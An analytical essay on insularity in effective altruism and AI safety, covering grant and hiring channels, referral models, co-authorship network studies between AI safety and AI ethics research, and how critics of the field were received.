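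They were more confident about the harm. People hesitate to criticise their friends' projects, and networks tend to bring in similar people. Employers used to trusting friends of friends may have no safeguards when someone without the expected values arrives. Relying on acquaintance also stops working as a group grows. In a group of fifty, nearly all of the 1,225 pairs can know each other, but the roughly 1,100 people who worked in AI safety in 2025 form about 604,000 pairs, too many for that to be possible.

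These harms are plausible, but the member couldn't say how much reliance on personal networks would cause them, or whether EA had reached that level. The member accepted that most communities have the same fault, but denied that this excused a movement with such high ambitions.

### Who takes open applications in 2026

Coefficient Giving still finds most of its grantees directly and runs open calls only occasionally. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, its largest recent open call in AI policy, invited short expressions of interest from anyone in any country and suggested spending no more than an hour on the form. Coefficient Giving closed it on 25 January 2026 so that staff could spend more time looking for gaps themselves. It expects to open more such calls but has not decided when.

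Some of its other programmes have stayed open. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* describes one for projects that build the field's capacity to deal with advanced AI, with average grants of around $300,000 and no closing date. CSDE's *New Coefficient Giving Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk*, a notice from a research centre at the University of Washington, describes another with rolling applications. Granted AI, a grants website, has a copy of the funder's application page that also lists support for individuals who want to change career. The copy was meant for applicants in May 2026 but still included the AI governance call, which had closed, so newcomers who rely on such lists may waste time. It also reports that the funder's science team has historically funded only 1–2% of unsolicited proposals. Many of those proposals were probably weak or unsuitable, but a researcher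 who emails an idea still has little reason to expect funding.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, takes applications all year and expected to give away $20–40 million in its 2026 rounds. To be sure of consideration in a round, an applicant must first get a smaller "Speculation Grant" from one of a group of trusted people selected by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers. Applicants request this grant automatically when they submit the application form, so they don't need to know any of these people. The fund says that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. This figure doesn't measure an applicant's chance of getting one, because an application usually needs the grant to be evaluated, so most of those who failed to get one aren't counted.

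The Long-Term Future Fund, for years the obvious place for an unknown individual to apply for a grant, is shutting down. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) explains that its managers decided to step back. EA Funds has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, which accepts applications from individuals and new organisations, aims to keep applications open permanently, and promises quarterly reports on what it funds and why. The new fund started with about $1 million, whereas the old one had paid out $12.16 million in sixteen months.

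The best-known job board is now fairly open to employers. 80,000 Hours lists publicly advertised vacancies, takes suggestions through a form, and warns that it may miss new organisations and jobs outside the United States and Britain. In July 2026 it stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, according to its *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026). Its *Half-year update* for late 2025 attributes around 181 new placements to the board, based on a survey of 91 organisations.

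80,000 Hours also recruits less publicly, through a headhunting team. De Santis, who coordinated a 2026 hiring notice for the team, reported 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter. Software picks names from a database of more than 16,000 candidates, and a headhunter then refines the list. 80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead*, a job advertisement for the same team, estimates a one in six chance that the person eventually hired is someone the team suggested. Some of these hires would have applied anyway. The service can help people without friends in the field, since a hiring manager can find them by their skills, but people who are not in the database won't know that a search took place.

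### Shared homes, shared funders and closed conversations

Transformer's 2025 article on insularity gives the most detailed published account of how professional and private ties overlap in AI safety. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, had previously worked at OpenAI, and when the article was published he led safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. The article describes such ties as normal among safety researchers in the Bay Area.

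A conflict of interest exists when a private tie could influence a professional decision, whether or not it does. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these tensions in good faith, and the article does not identify a grant that anyone won through a relationship. It argues that the ties at least create the appearance of a conflict and can let a few ideas dominate the field. Its example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how an AI model computes its answers. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributed the field's enthusiasm for it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Hendrycks is not a neutral source, because he considers this research misguided, and university departments also follow research fashions.

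Two newcomers described the same arrangements from outside in 2026. One, who worked in business software in Bangalore, had discovered EA and AI safety about three months before finishing a career bootcamp run by the Centre for Effective Altruism in June. They found the community livelier than almost any they had encountered, but compared it to a fashionable district whose cafes most people can only talk about online. They believed people still shared many opportunities in closed conversations, and thought efforts to diversify had focused on race and gender while neglecting geography, class and education. Several others on the course agreed. The newcomer asked readers to point out any suitable jobs they had overlooked, which was sensible because three months is too short a time to learn whether such jobs are unadvertised or don't exist.

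The other newcomer, a designer of AI products, wrote *The Cost of a Closed Loop* under a pseudonym after more than a year of trying to work on AI and animal welfare. They got in easily at first, through a hackathon and a fellowship. Then one organisation rejected them three times in nine months, while showing the designer's product to potential funders and asking them to volunteer as a graphic designer. A course provider turned them down for its technical course, recommended its non-technical one, and rejected them from that two days later. Meanwhile, they saw the same people become fellows, then facilitators, then founders. Another programme reversed its rejection after the designer asked for feedback, so persistence sometimes gets an applicant reconsidered without a friend's help.

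The designer blames referrals and sexism, but most of the rejections followed an application, and the essay does not establish that the successful applicants had been referred or were less able. It reports that two of 31 technical staff at one AI safety organisation were women, as were two of 12 fellows at another. EA as a whole is about 29% women. An employer choosing at random from a pool like that would end up with two or fewer women among 12 people about 28% of the time, so the second figure is weak evidence of bias. The same result among 31 people would occur only about 0.2% of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the first figure, but the shortage of women among applicants for technical jobs could account for much of it.

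### The case for using networks

*EA is vetting-constrained*, a 2019 post, argued that the movement's main shortage was people able to judge projects, rather than money or talent. A typical Coefficient Giving investigation lasts one to three months and requires around 20 hours from the potential grantee. If 200 applicants each went through that, they would spend 4,000 hours in total, or about two years of full-time work, and most would get nothing. Approaching only a few likely people spares everyone else that work. But a short first form can save much of the same time, and the AI governance call used one.

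Hiring mistakes can also be expensive. Rethink Priorities asked the 25 leaders it surveyed in 2024 how much would make them indifferent between their first and second choice for a job. The average answer was $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. These are rough guesses, because respondents found the question difficult and their answers ranged over two or three orders of magnitude. An employer who believes the best candidate is worth that much more than the next should vet carefully, but should also worry about excellent candidates whom nobody on the staff has met.

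Some grants can do harm that is hard to reverse, such as paying a combative person to represent the field to politicians or a careless one to handle dangerous information. How cautious a funder should be depends on how bad the worst projects are compared with how good the best ones are. A commenter on the EA Forum illustrated this with invented numbers. If one project out of 100 is worth 1,000, four do 100 worth of damage each and the rest achieve nothing, funding all of them yields a net gain of 600. If two are worth 1,000 each and three do 1,000 worth of damage each, funding all of them yields a net loss of 1,000. The commenter thought longtermist projects were closer to the first case, and that the best ones often look unpromising at first. If so, a funder that sticks to familiar people may lose more by missing a great project than it gains by avoiding bad ones.

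Ozy Brennan argues in *You can't join the secret inner circle of cool effective altruists* that a CV can't show whether someone is kind, reliable and sensible, so organisations fill many sensitive posts from their own networks. Brennan adds that for senior posts, the good opinion of former bosses and colleagues matters far more than anything a candidate does socially. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers sometimes learned from their contacts that an applicant had faked data, plagiarised or mistreated colleagues. No applicant would mention this, and the fund often couldn't publish it.

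But contacts can also mislead. One applicant to the fund had endorsements from community members, but when the managers read the proposal closely, they couldn't distinguish it from ordinary work on making AI more powerful. In another case, a manager was still looking into some worrying signs when a different funder paid for the project, and the worries proved unfounded. The most damaging error was to trust Sam Bankman-Fried, who was about as well connected in EA as anyone could be until his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

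The argument about reliability therefore supports asking people who have worked with a candidate. It is a much weaker reason to rely on people who have only lived with the candidate or met them at parties. Candidates from outside EA usually have former colleagues too, whom an employer can call.

### How people find jobs elsewhere

In *Getting a Job* (1974), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied 282 professional, technical and managerial workers in Newton, Massachusetts, who had recently changed jobs. About 56% had found their new job through a personal contact. When he asked some of them how often they had been seeing that contact, only about 17% said at least twice a week, and 28% said once a year or less. Granovetter explained that close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news, while a distant acquaintance knows different people.

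Karthik Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) later tested this idea in a much larger study, analysing experiments in which LinkedIn had randomly varied the new contacts it suggested to more than 20 million people. Weaker ties led to more job moves than strong ones, and moderately weak ties led to the most. By this account, a newcomer most needs a few acquaintances in different parts of the field, and someone whose friends all live in one house in Berkeley may hear of fewer openings than they expect.

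Employers have reasons to favour referrals. Stephen Burks and colleagues (2015) examined hiring at nine large firms, including call centres and trucking companies, and found that referred workers were less likely to quit and brought in more profit, though they were similar to other workers on most measures of skill. Amanda Pallais and Emily Glassberg Sands (2016) hired people through an online marketplace and found that referred workers performed better, even when they never worked with the person who had referred them. Referrals can therefore give employers real information, but they can also exclude people. When Lori Beaman and colleagues (2018) ran a recruitment drive in Malawi, men referred few women, although they could find qualified women when the researchers asked for them.

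Relying on contacts is therefore normal, and no comparable survey shows whether people in EA do it more than the workers in Newton did. A clearer difference is that more depends on each contact in EA. An engineer in Newton overlooked by one firm could try dozens of others with different owners, but an AI safety researcher overlooked by one large funder has few other funders to try, and several of those may ask the first funder's staff for an opinion.

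### Two invented examples

Suppose that 1,000 equally able people want 100 posts, and 200 of them have connections in the field. Employers fill 60 posts by referral, all from the connected group. They fill the other 40 openly, and the two groups get these in proportion to their size, so 8 go to connected people and 32 to unconnected people. In total, 34% of the connected people get a post (68 of 200), compared with 4% of the others (32 of 800).

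| Posts filled by referral | Chance if unconnected | Chance if connected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 8% | 18% |
| 60 | 4% | 34% |

Nobody in the example treats an open application unfairly. An auditor who looked only at the 40 open posts would find that both groups did equally well in them. Because all the applicants are equally able, the employers lose nothing, and only the people without connections are worse off.

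The employers do lose something if applicants vary in ability. If ability is distributed the same way in both groups, about 20 of the best 100 applicants will have connections, so at least 40 of the 60 posts filled by referral must go to people outside the best 100, however well the referrers judge their friends. That loss matters only if an open process would have chosen better people, and a hurried one might not.

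The second example is about how referrals affect the make-up of a staff over time. Let *x* be a group's share of the staff and *q* its share of the pool of possible applicants. The employer makes a share *r* of its hires by referral. Staff make a share *i* of their referrals from their own group and choose the rest from the whole pool, regardless of group.

Once every post has changed hands, open hiring has contributed (1 − *r*)*q* to the group's new share. Referrals have contributed *r*[*ix* + (1 − *i*)*q*]. Together these come to

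*q* + *r*·*i*·(*x* − *q*).

Each full turnover thus shrinks the gap between the staff and the pool to *r*·*i* times its former size. The table starts with a staff that is 70% men and a pool that is 50% men.

| *r*·*i* | Men after one turnover | Men after two turnovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 56% | 52% |
| 0.6 | 62% | 57% |
| 0.95 | 69% | 68% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |

*The Cost of a Closed Loop* argues that referrals keep EA mostly male, because three out of four people refer someone of their own gender. The essay cites no study for that figure. In the model, an evenly split pool produces it when *i* = 0.5, because staff keep half their referrals within their own gender and half of the rest match by chance. Even if an employer hired only by referral, the share of men would then fall from 70% to 60% and then to 55%, so referral at that level would slow change but not prevent it. The composition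 would stay fixed only if nearly every hire came by referral and nearly every referral stayed within the group.

A full turnover may take ten years, though, which is a long time for someone looking for a job now. In the model, the pool stays the same and everyone refers equally often. But if people first hear about the field from friends, the pool will come to resemble the staff, and the imbalance can last even if an employer stops using referrals. Brian Rubineau and Roberto Fernandez (2013) showed with a more detailed simulation that referrers' behaviour greatly increases segregation, and that employers can undo most or all of the effect by influencing who makes referrals and whom they refer.

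### Remedies

Open calls help people hear about opportunities, and placements from the 80,000 Hours job board suggest that advertising reaches people whom employers then hire. Open calls have less effect on what happens after someone applies. Coefficient Giving welcomed outsiders to its AI governance call but preferred applicants with a track record and a connection to an established institution. It told applicants that familiarity with its perspective would probably improve their chances, and that most would get no feedback on their expression of interest.

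The former head of an AI policy group that closed in 2025 for lack of money has proposed that funders also publish scoring rules. They previously ran grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties, where independent judges awarded points for stated results and the scores were public. The former head also checked the backgrounds of AI safety grantmakers at five large funders and found nobody who had made grants at an organisation outside EA. All five funders had declined to support the group, which gave its former head a grievance, but the proposal has merit because grantmakers would have to write down why they were departing from a score, making it harder to favour a friend without noticing. One grantmaker objected that applicants would chase points, for instance by arranging hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. Funders can reduce that risk by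 scoring the quality of the meetings and keeping the right to overrule the total.

Work tests have better evidence behind them. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) reviewed decades of research on hiring and estimated a correlation of about 0.33 between work-sample tests and job performance, compared with 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. In Brennan's experience, EA employers use blinded work trials far more often than other employers do, partly to stop people from hiring their friends. Nobody has published figures on this.

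Hiding names does not always help outsiders. When Luc Behaghel and colleagues (2015) studied anonymous CVs in France, the participating firms became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates, possibly because they could no longer make allowances for them. In a field as small as AI safety, an assessor may also recognise a candidate by their ideas or style. A blinded test helps only the people who get to take it. In the first invented example, testing all applicants for the 40 open posts would not change how the 60 referral posts were filled.

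Conflict-of-interest rules usually require people to declare close ties and stay out of decisions about their friends, partners and recent collaborators. The evidence suggests that these rules are necessary but don't prevent favouritism on their own. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold (1997) obtained the scores that Sweden's Medical Research Council had given to applicants for research fellowships. Reviewers did not score applicants with whom they were affiliated, but the other reviewers still gave those applicants higher scores than equally productive applicants without such ties, apparently as a favour to their colleagues. In a small field, strict rules may also exclude everyone who understands the proposal. A funder could bring in a reviewer from a neighbouring discipline and publish the ties it knows about, so that outsiders can at least check for a pattern of favouritism.

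Regranting means giving several people their own budgets and letting each decide what to fund, as the platform Manifund does. This helps outsiders if those people know different parts of the world, but not if they all socialise together, because the grants then go to the same contacts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund changes its evaluators from round to round, and Tallinn chooses them partly by chance, which should also help outsiders.

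Having more funders also makes it more likely that a bad project will be funded, because a project that one funder has rejected for good but private reasons needs only one other to accept it. Some donors told a Long-Term Future Fund manager that they had backed projects because they were sure the fund would have done so. The fund had already rejected several of those projects. New funders can avoid this by asking older ones for their opinion, but if they always follow it, applicants in effect have only one funder.

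Arranged introductions are meant to give newcomers the acquaintances they lack. *Learnings from a viral LinkedIn post* describes a 2026 pilot of such introductions, which the newcomer from Bangalore is running. The organiser expected to introduce committed people to programmes and researchers, but after about 11 of 27 calls had found that many callers needed someone to explain what AI safety was before an introduction would be of much use.

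For people who do know, the best reason to expect introductions to work is the LinkedIn experiments, in which suggesting new acquaintances changed who moved jobs. However, those experiments tested a website's suggestions across the whole labour market, and a busy researcher may not respond to an arranged call as a LinkedIn user does to a suggested contact. A training programme could test whether introductions help by randomly choosing half of the applicants who narrowly missed a place, introducing each of them to two working researchers, and comparing the two halves' jobs and grants a year later.

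## Co-authorship between AI safety and other research

Friendships and referrals leave few public records, but research papers list their authors, so anyone can map collaborations among thousands of people without interviewing them. The best-known map of this kind shows that more than four in five collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies harms such as biased decisions and surveillance. This figure is weaker evidence of exclusion than it seems.

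### What a co-authorship network records

In a co-authorship network, each person is a point, and a tie joins two people who have written a paper together. Homophily is the share of ties that join people in the same group. If 80 of 100 ties join two physicists or two biologists, and the other 20 join a physicist to a biologist, homophily is 80%.

A co-authorship map doesn't show why two people haven't published together. A safety researcher and an ethicist may never have met, they may have met but found no project in common, or one may have proposed a paper and heard nothing back. Only the last case involves a rebuff. The map also omits people who tried to enter the field and never published.

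Co-authorship is also an imperfect guide to who knows whom. *Why social networks are different from other types of networks* treats it as a true social tie, because people who write a paper together have very probably met. Pepe (2011), in *The relationship between acquaintanceship and coauthorship in scientific collaboration networks*, checked this at a sensor research centre spread over five Californian universities. The centre's publications contained 1,747 co-author ties, and a survey found 4,805 ties between people who had met and would greet each other. For about 35% of the co-author ties, the survey recorded no acquaintance. Only half of the researchers answered it, so some of these pairs had probably met.

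About three quarters of the acquaintance ties at the centre were between people who had not written a paper together. This gap matters more for exclusion than the reverse. If AI safety is similar, a co-authorship map misses most of the acquaintances through whom people might hear about a job.

### The study by Roytburg and Miller

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or secure machine learning. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

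The language model was needed because the keywords alone produced many false positives. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. Two people later checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to score each paper, dividing its safety matches by all its matches. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything between is mixed. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers. They then dropped everyone with only one paper, because the network would otherwise be too sparse to analyse. Of the 4,564 authors who remained, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics and 2,328 were mixed.

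Homophily, the share of ties that joined researchers in the same field, was 83.1% in this network. Of the ties involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. Roytburg and Miller tested whether chance could produce such rates by comparing the network with 2,000 randomised versions. In 1,000 of these they shuffled the field labels among the authors and left the ties alone. In the other 1,000 they rewired the ties but kept each author's number of ties the same. The real network was more divided than almost all of the randomised ones.

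### Working out the random rate

Both group rates are lower than the overall rate because a tie between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher counts against each group's rate but only once in the overall figure. The overall rate is therefore not an average of the two group rates and need not fall between them.

Let *S* be the number of ties within safety, *E* the number within ethics and *C* the number across. The published rates are then

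- safety: *S* / (*S* + *C*) = 0.735
- ethics: *E* / (*E* + *C*) = 0.682
- overall: (*S* + *E*) / (*S* + *E* + *C*).

Suppose there are 100 co-authorship ties between safety and ethics. The safety rate then gives *S* = 100 × 0.735 / 0.265, or about 277 ties within safety, and the ethics rate gives *E* = 100 × 0.682 / 0.318, or about 214 ties within ethics. The overall rate is therefore 491 / 591, or 83.1%, which matches the published figure.

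The share of ties that would fall within a group under random mixing can be calculated from the same figures, if mixed authors are set aside as a category of their own. Every tie has two ends, so 591 ties have 1,182 ends. Safety researchers hold 2 × 277 + 100 = 654 of these, or 55.3%, and ethics researchers hold the other 44.7%. If the ends paired up at random, the share of ties within a group would be 0.553² + 0.447², or about 51%.

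So 83.1% should be compared with 51%, not with zero. The assortativity coefficient makes this comparison by dividing the excess over the random rate by the largest excess possible:

(0.831 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) ≈ 0.66.

A value of 0 means that people mix at random, and 1 means that the groups never work together. The value for the safety and ethics groups is about two thirds.

### Labels that depend on the ties

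The labels exaggerate this separation. Pure safety and pure ethics authors have written only papers of that one kind, so they can never have written a paper with each other. Every tie between the two fields must therefore involve at least one mixed author. Since a count with only two groups reproduces the published rate, Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned each mixed author to the field that author leans towards. They don't explain how, which matters because mixed authors are 51% of the network.

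More generally, writing a paper together makes two people more likely to have the same label. Two authors who wrote all their papers together would always share a label, even if they had chosen each other without regard to field. Shuffling the labels among authors removes this effect, so the real network would look more divided than the shuffled ones even if nobody preferred to work within their own field.

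Roytburg and Miller also built a network that mostly avoids this problem. It links papers that share an author, so each label comes from the paper's own words. Homophily there was 71.2%. The same arithmetic gives a random rate of 52% and an assortativity of about 0.40. Roytburg and Miller think a few interdisciplinary authors make the literature look more integrated than its researchers are, but part of the difference between the two networks may come from the author labels. The paper network also gives prolific authors extra weight, since someone with 20 papers creates 190 ties and someone with two creates one. Even so, 0.40 is probably the better estimate of how separate the two fields are.

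### The bridging authors

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. (The abstract refers to 5% of papers, but the results table counts authors.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that exchange between the fields is fragile and depends on a handful of people.

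This is less striking when compared with the randomised networks, where the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% on 86.4% after the labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people in a typical co-authorship network write with many others, and it would appear between almost any two groups of authors.

The removal test has a similar weakness. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains running through the top 1% fell to zero, which they present as a sign of fragility. But it also fell to zero in both randomised networks. When they removed 200 authors, the share running through the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties. Removal did increase homophily, to 85.8% without the top 100 authors and 90.7% without the top 400, so these authors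 do bring the fields closer together.

Distances between researchers are a better sign of a real but modest gap. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers could do so. By this measure, an ethics researcher is slightly further from another random ethics researcher than from a random safety researcher.

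### How ordinary specialities compare

People mostly write papers with others who know the same subject. If a cryptographer rarely publishes with graphics researchers, exclusion is not usually the reason. The separation of AI safety from other research would be evidence of unusual closure only if it were greater than is normal between specialities.

*Analysis of Computer Science Communities Based on DBLP* (Biryukov and Dong, 2010) provides a rough baseline from the leading conferences in 14 areas of computer science. It counts how many of an author's co-authors came from the same area. A comparable count for AI safety includes each tie between two safety researchers twice, because both gain a co-author in the field. By this count, 554 of 654 ties, or 85%, are within safety. The table applies the assortativity formula to each field separately, using the field's share of all authors as the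 rate expected by chance.

| Field | Co-authors from the same field | Random rate | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics and computer vision | 73% | 7% | 0.7 |
| AI safety, compared with AI ethics | 85% | 55% | 0.7 |
| Language processing and information retrieval | 63% | 6% | 0.6 |
| Databases | 56% | 19% | 0.5 |
| Security | 40% | 2% | 0.4 |

AI safety falls within the range, at the high end. The comparison is crude because the computer science data end in 2009 and many authors in those data belong to several areas.

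More recently, Zhou and Karaman (2025), in *Networks of the Future*, found a similar pattern among 2,860 authors who study how people and AI systems work in teams. Collaboration was 70 times as likely between authors in the same subject area, and 967 times as likely between authors at the same institution. In Roytburg and Miller's author network, ties within a group are only about five times as common, relative to chance, as ties across groups, but the gap between 5 and 70 means little by itself because the figures come from different models and Zhou and Karaman used finer subject categories. The institutional figure is more informative. If safety researchers and ethicists work in different departments or companies, that separation alone could keep them from writing papers together.

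### Work that conference papers miss

The sample of twelve conferences also misses much of the community that people complain about. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they haven't passed peer review and including them might count the same work twice. Their sample also has no journals, company reports or forum posts, although much of the community's research circulates on forums.

Some of the community's main topics hardly appear at large machine learning conferences. Of 2,328 safety papers accepted at three of these conferences since 2019, nine were about AI control, which means keeping a system safe even if it tries to misbehave. Five were about "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait in order to study it. Most conference papers on safety also have no visible tie to the field's own organisations or funders, so the habits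 of the researchers who wrote them are poor evidence about members of effective altruism.

Dropping authors with a single paper removed 78% of authors, presumably including most newcomers, whose experience matters most to a study of exclusion.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) included preprints in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They gathered 1,780 safety papers, partly from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences. A language model graded each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to a separate agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 were openly hostile.

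Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. Someone writing about faster ways to detect biased hiring software has no particular reason to discuss AI takeover. The sample also favours a finding of separation, because it takes safety papers from known safety researchers and ethics papers from ethics conferences. The 95.4% figure describes what people write about. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave it to researchers who do fieldwork to find out whether the communities themselves can be joined.

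### The 200-paper canon

Social science doctoral students at Columbia University mapped co-authorship within AI safety in *What holds AI safety together*, a 2026 LessWrong post. They chose 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, starting from landmark papers and checking their choices against four expert reading lists. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, and over 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network, compared with 19% in Zhou and Karaman's field.

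Elite universities were the most central institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but ranked much lower in centrality, which the students interpret as insularity. People who had changed affiliation connected the network. They made up less than 10% of authors but over 60% of the most central ones, and most had moved in mid-career. The students compare AI safety to a trading zone, where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power while remaining independent.

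The students report an assortativity of 0.087, close to random mixing. This doesn't contradict the 0.66 for safety and ethics, because they appear to compare types of institution, such as universities and companies, rather than subjects. Safety researchers could co-author freely across universities and companies and still never write with an ethicist.

The study's main weakness is its selection of papers. The students wanted the papers that practitioners regard as the canon, so their sample would miss outsiders' papers that insiders ignored, and their map can't show who failed to gain acceptance. Commenters on the post also thought 200 papers were too few, and one pointed out that the MATS training programme alone had contributed to about 185. Fellows at such programmes often list their university as their affiliation, which could make universities look more central than they are. The students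 agreed to check this.

It is also unclear how insular the laboratories are. In the larger set of 2,328 conference papers, DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 but led only 42, so they often join projects that other people run. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep some research in-house, whatever their staff think of outsiders.

### Research on global catastrophic risk

In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, a review of the wider literature on catastrophes, Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched an open database for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", found 3,437 documents and kept 1,105. They linked documents that cite the same sources, a method called bibliographic coupling, which shows who reads the same things rather than who works together.

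The documents formed ten clusters, on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. Every cluster shared some references with every other. Most of the smaller clusters overlapped more with another specialised cluster than with the field's founding texts, so these researchers don't all draw on one short reading list. But the clusters were partly bound to be connected, because the team discarded documents that shared no references with the main group, except for a few restored by hand.

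Authorship was much more concentrated. A small group had written most of the documents in two clusters, one on the field's foundations and one on food security after a disaster, but not in the other clusters. Many of the most prolific authors worked at four institutes. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed about 60% of the publications. About 75% of authors were men, judging by first names. None of the ten most prolific was a woman. Jehn and colleagues think the small number of institutes makes it hard for people in other countries to start work on these topics.

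That is plausible, but the search terms favour the same institutes. The sample leaves out researchers who model the collapse of harvests after a volcanic eruption but never write "global catastrophic risk". Several members of the team also work at two of the four institutes, and the team voted on which clusters were relevant. An outsider might have defined the field more broadly and found it less concentrated.

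### A comparison that would test exclusion

The simplest improvement would be to apply Roytburg and Miller's method to other pairs of neighbouring fields, such as security and cryptography. If their figures were also near 83%, the figure for safety and ethics would need no special explanation. *Collaboration in sensor network research* (2009) found that assortativity by academic department at the centre Pepe studied rose at first and later fell as the centre became more interdisciplinary. Tracking co-authorship in AI safety over time in the same way could show whether its researchers have collaborated more with other fields as it has grown.

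Neither comparison would separate shared interests from favouritism towards insiders. To do that, researchers would have to label people by ties to the community that existed before the joint paper, such as a grant from one of its funders or a place on one of its training programmes. They could then compare pairs of authors who work on the same topic, in the same city and at the same career stage. If insiders still wrote with each other much more often than with equally qualified outsiders, subject matter and distance would not explain the difference.

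The most direct test is the share of first-time authors at a conference who had never written with anyone already published there. Biryukov and Dong found that this share was 43% at STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, and 80% at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics. Nobody has published this figure for AI safety. It would need to cover preprints and Alignment Forum posts as well as conference papers, and it would still miss people who gave up before publishing anything. A figure of only 10% or 20% would support the complaint that newcomers need connections much more strongly than any homophily rate does.

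## Exclusion of critics, other disciplines and the public

Disputes over criticism leave a better record of possible exclusion than a co-authorship map, which can't show whether anyone turned a researcher away. Some critics have described publicly how others discouraged them, and funders and senior members have replied. Nearly all of these disputes concern existential risk or AI, so they are weak evidence about the movement's work on global health.

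### Rejecting a claim and excluding its author

All research communities have to reject claims, which means considering them and deciding that they are false or badly supported. A community excludes the person who made a claim when that person loses money, invitations, colleagues or a hearing because of it. A journal that turns down a physicist's paper on cold fusion has not excluded the physicist if its editors would still give the physicist's next paper a fair reading.

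A group can also reward criticism of its details while discouraging criticism of its premises. In January 2023, about ten EA members published a long anonymous critique of the movement in which they called the first kind of criticism shallow and the second deep. For example, telling a charity evaluator to rate a programme 12% higher is a shallow critique, even if the number was hard to work out, while telling it that cost-effectiveness estimates are the wrong way to choose charities is a deep one.

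The anonymous group's definition of a deep critique also covers tone and politics. They say deep critiques often attack prominent people, sound like the work of an outsider and come from a different political outlook, while shallow ones use the movement's own vocabulary and don't criticize capitalism. This makes their claim that EA resists deep critiques hard to test, since readers might dislike such a piece for its tone rather than its premises. A simpler measure is how much of the movement's work would have to change if the critic were right. Tone doesn't affect that measure, so a polite technical paper can count as a deep critique.

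### The reception of *Democratising Risk*

Carla Zoe Cremer, who had argued against value alignment in 2020, wrote a second critique with Luke Kemp. She was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and he was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), two of the field's main academic centres. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that the field had developed around a single outlook, which it called the techno-utopian approach. This approach combines strong longtermism, total utilitarianism (which aims to maximise total well-being) and transhumanism (which sees value in people becoming or creating posthuman beings).

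Bostrom's definition of existential risk, for example, counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress would therefore fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspected that few people would accept this, and wanted far more research into what the public thinks. They argued that relying on one unrepresentative view is dangerous when so much is uncertain, not that the view is false. They proposed studying how humanity might die out separately from the ethics of what its future should contain, bringing in more disciplines, and making policy more democratically. Their criticism is deep because it would change what the field counts as a catastrophe.

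Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021). The published text was version 28. At least 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Many gave careful and friendly criticism, but others accused Cremer and Kemp of poor scholarship or bad intentions. According to Cremer, some senior scholars insisted that the field welcomed criticism and then tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. She said she and Kemp did not know whether these fears were warranted. The two lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

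Funders replied in the comments on Cremer's post. William MacAskill apologised for what the authors had gone through and offered to help find money for critical work. A representative of Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had warned the authors did not speak for it, and the head of EA Funds also offered to support critiques. A former CEA employee who was about to join Open Philanthropy found retaliation inconceivable, because FHI had received steady Open Philanthropy grants while employing dozens of researchers with their own opinions, and CSER appeared to have no Open Philanthropy funding to lose. The former employee had spent a lot of time looking for a proven case of a funder punishing a critic and had never found one.

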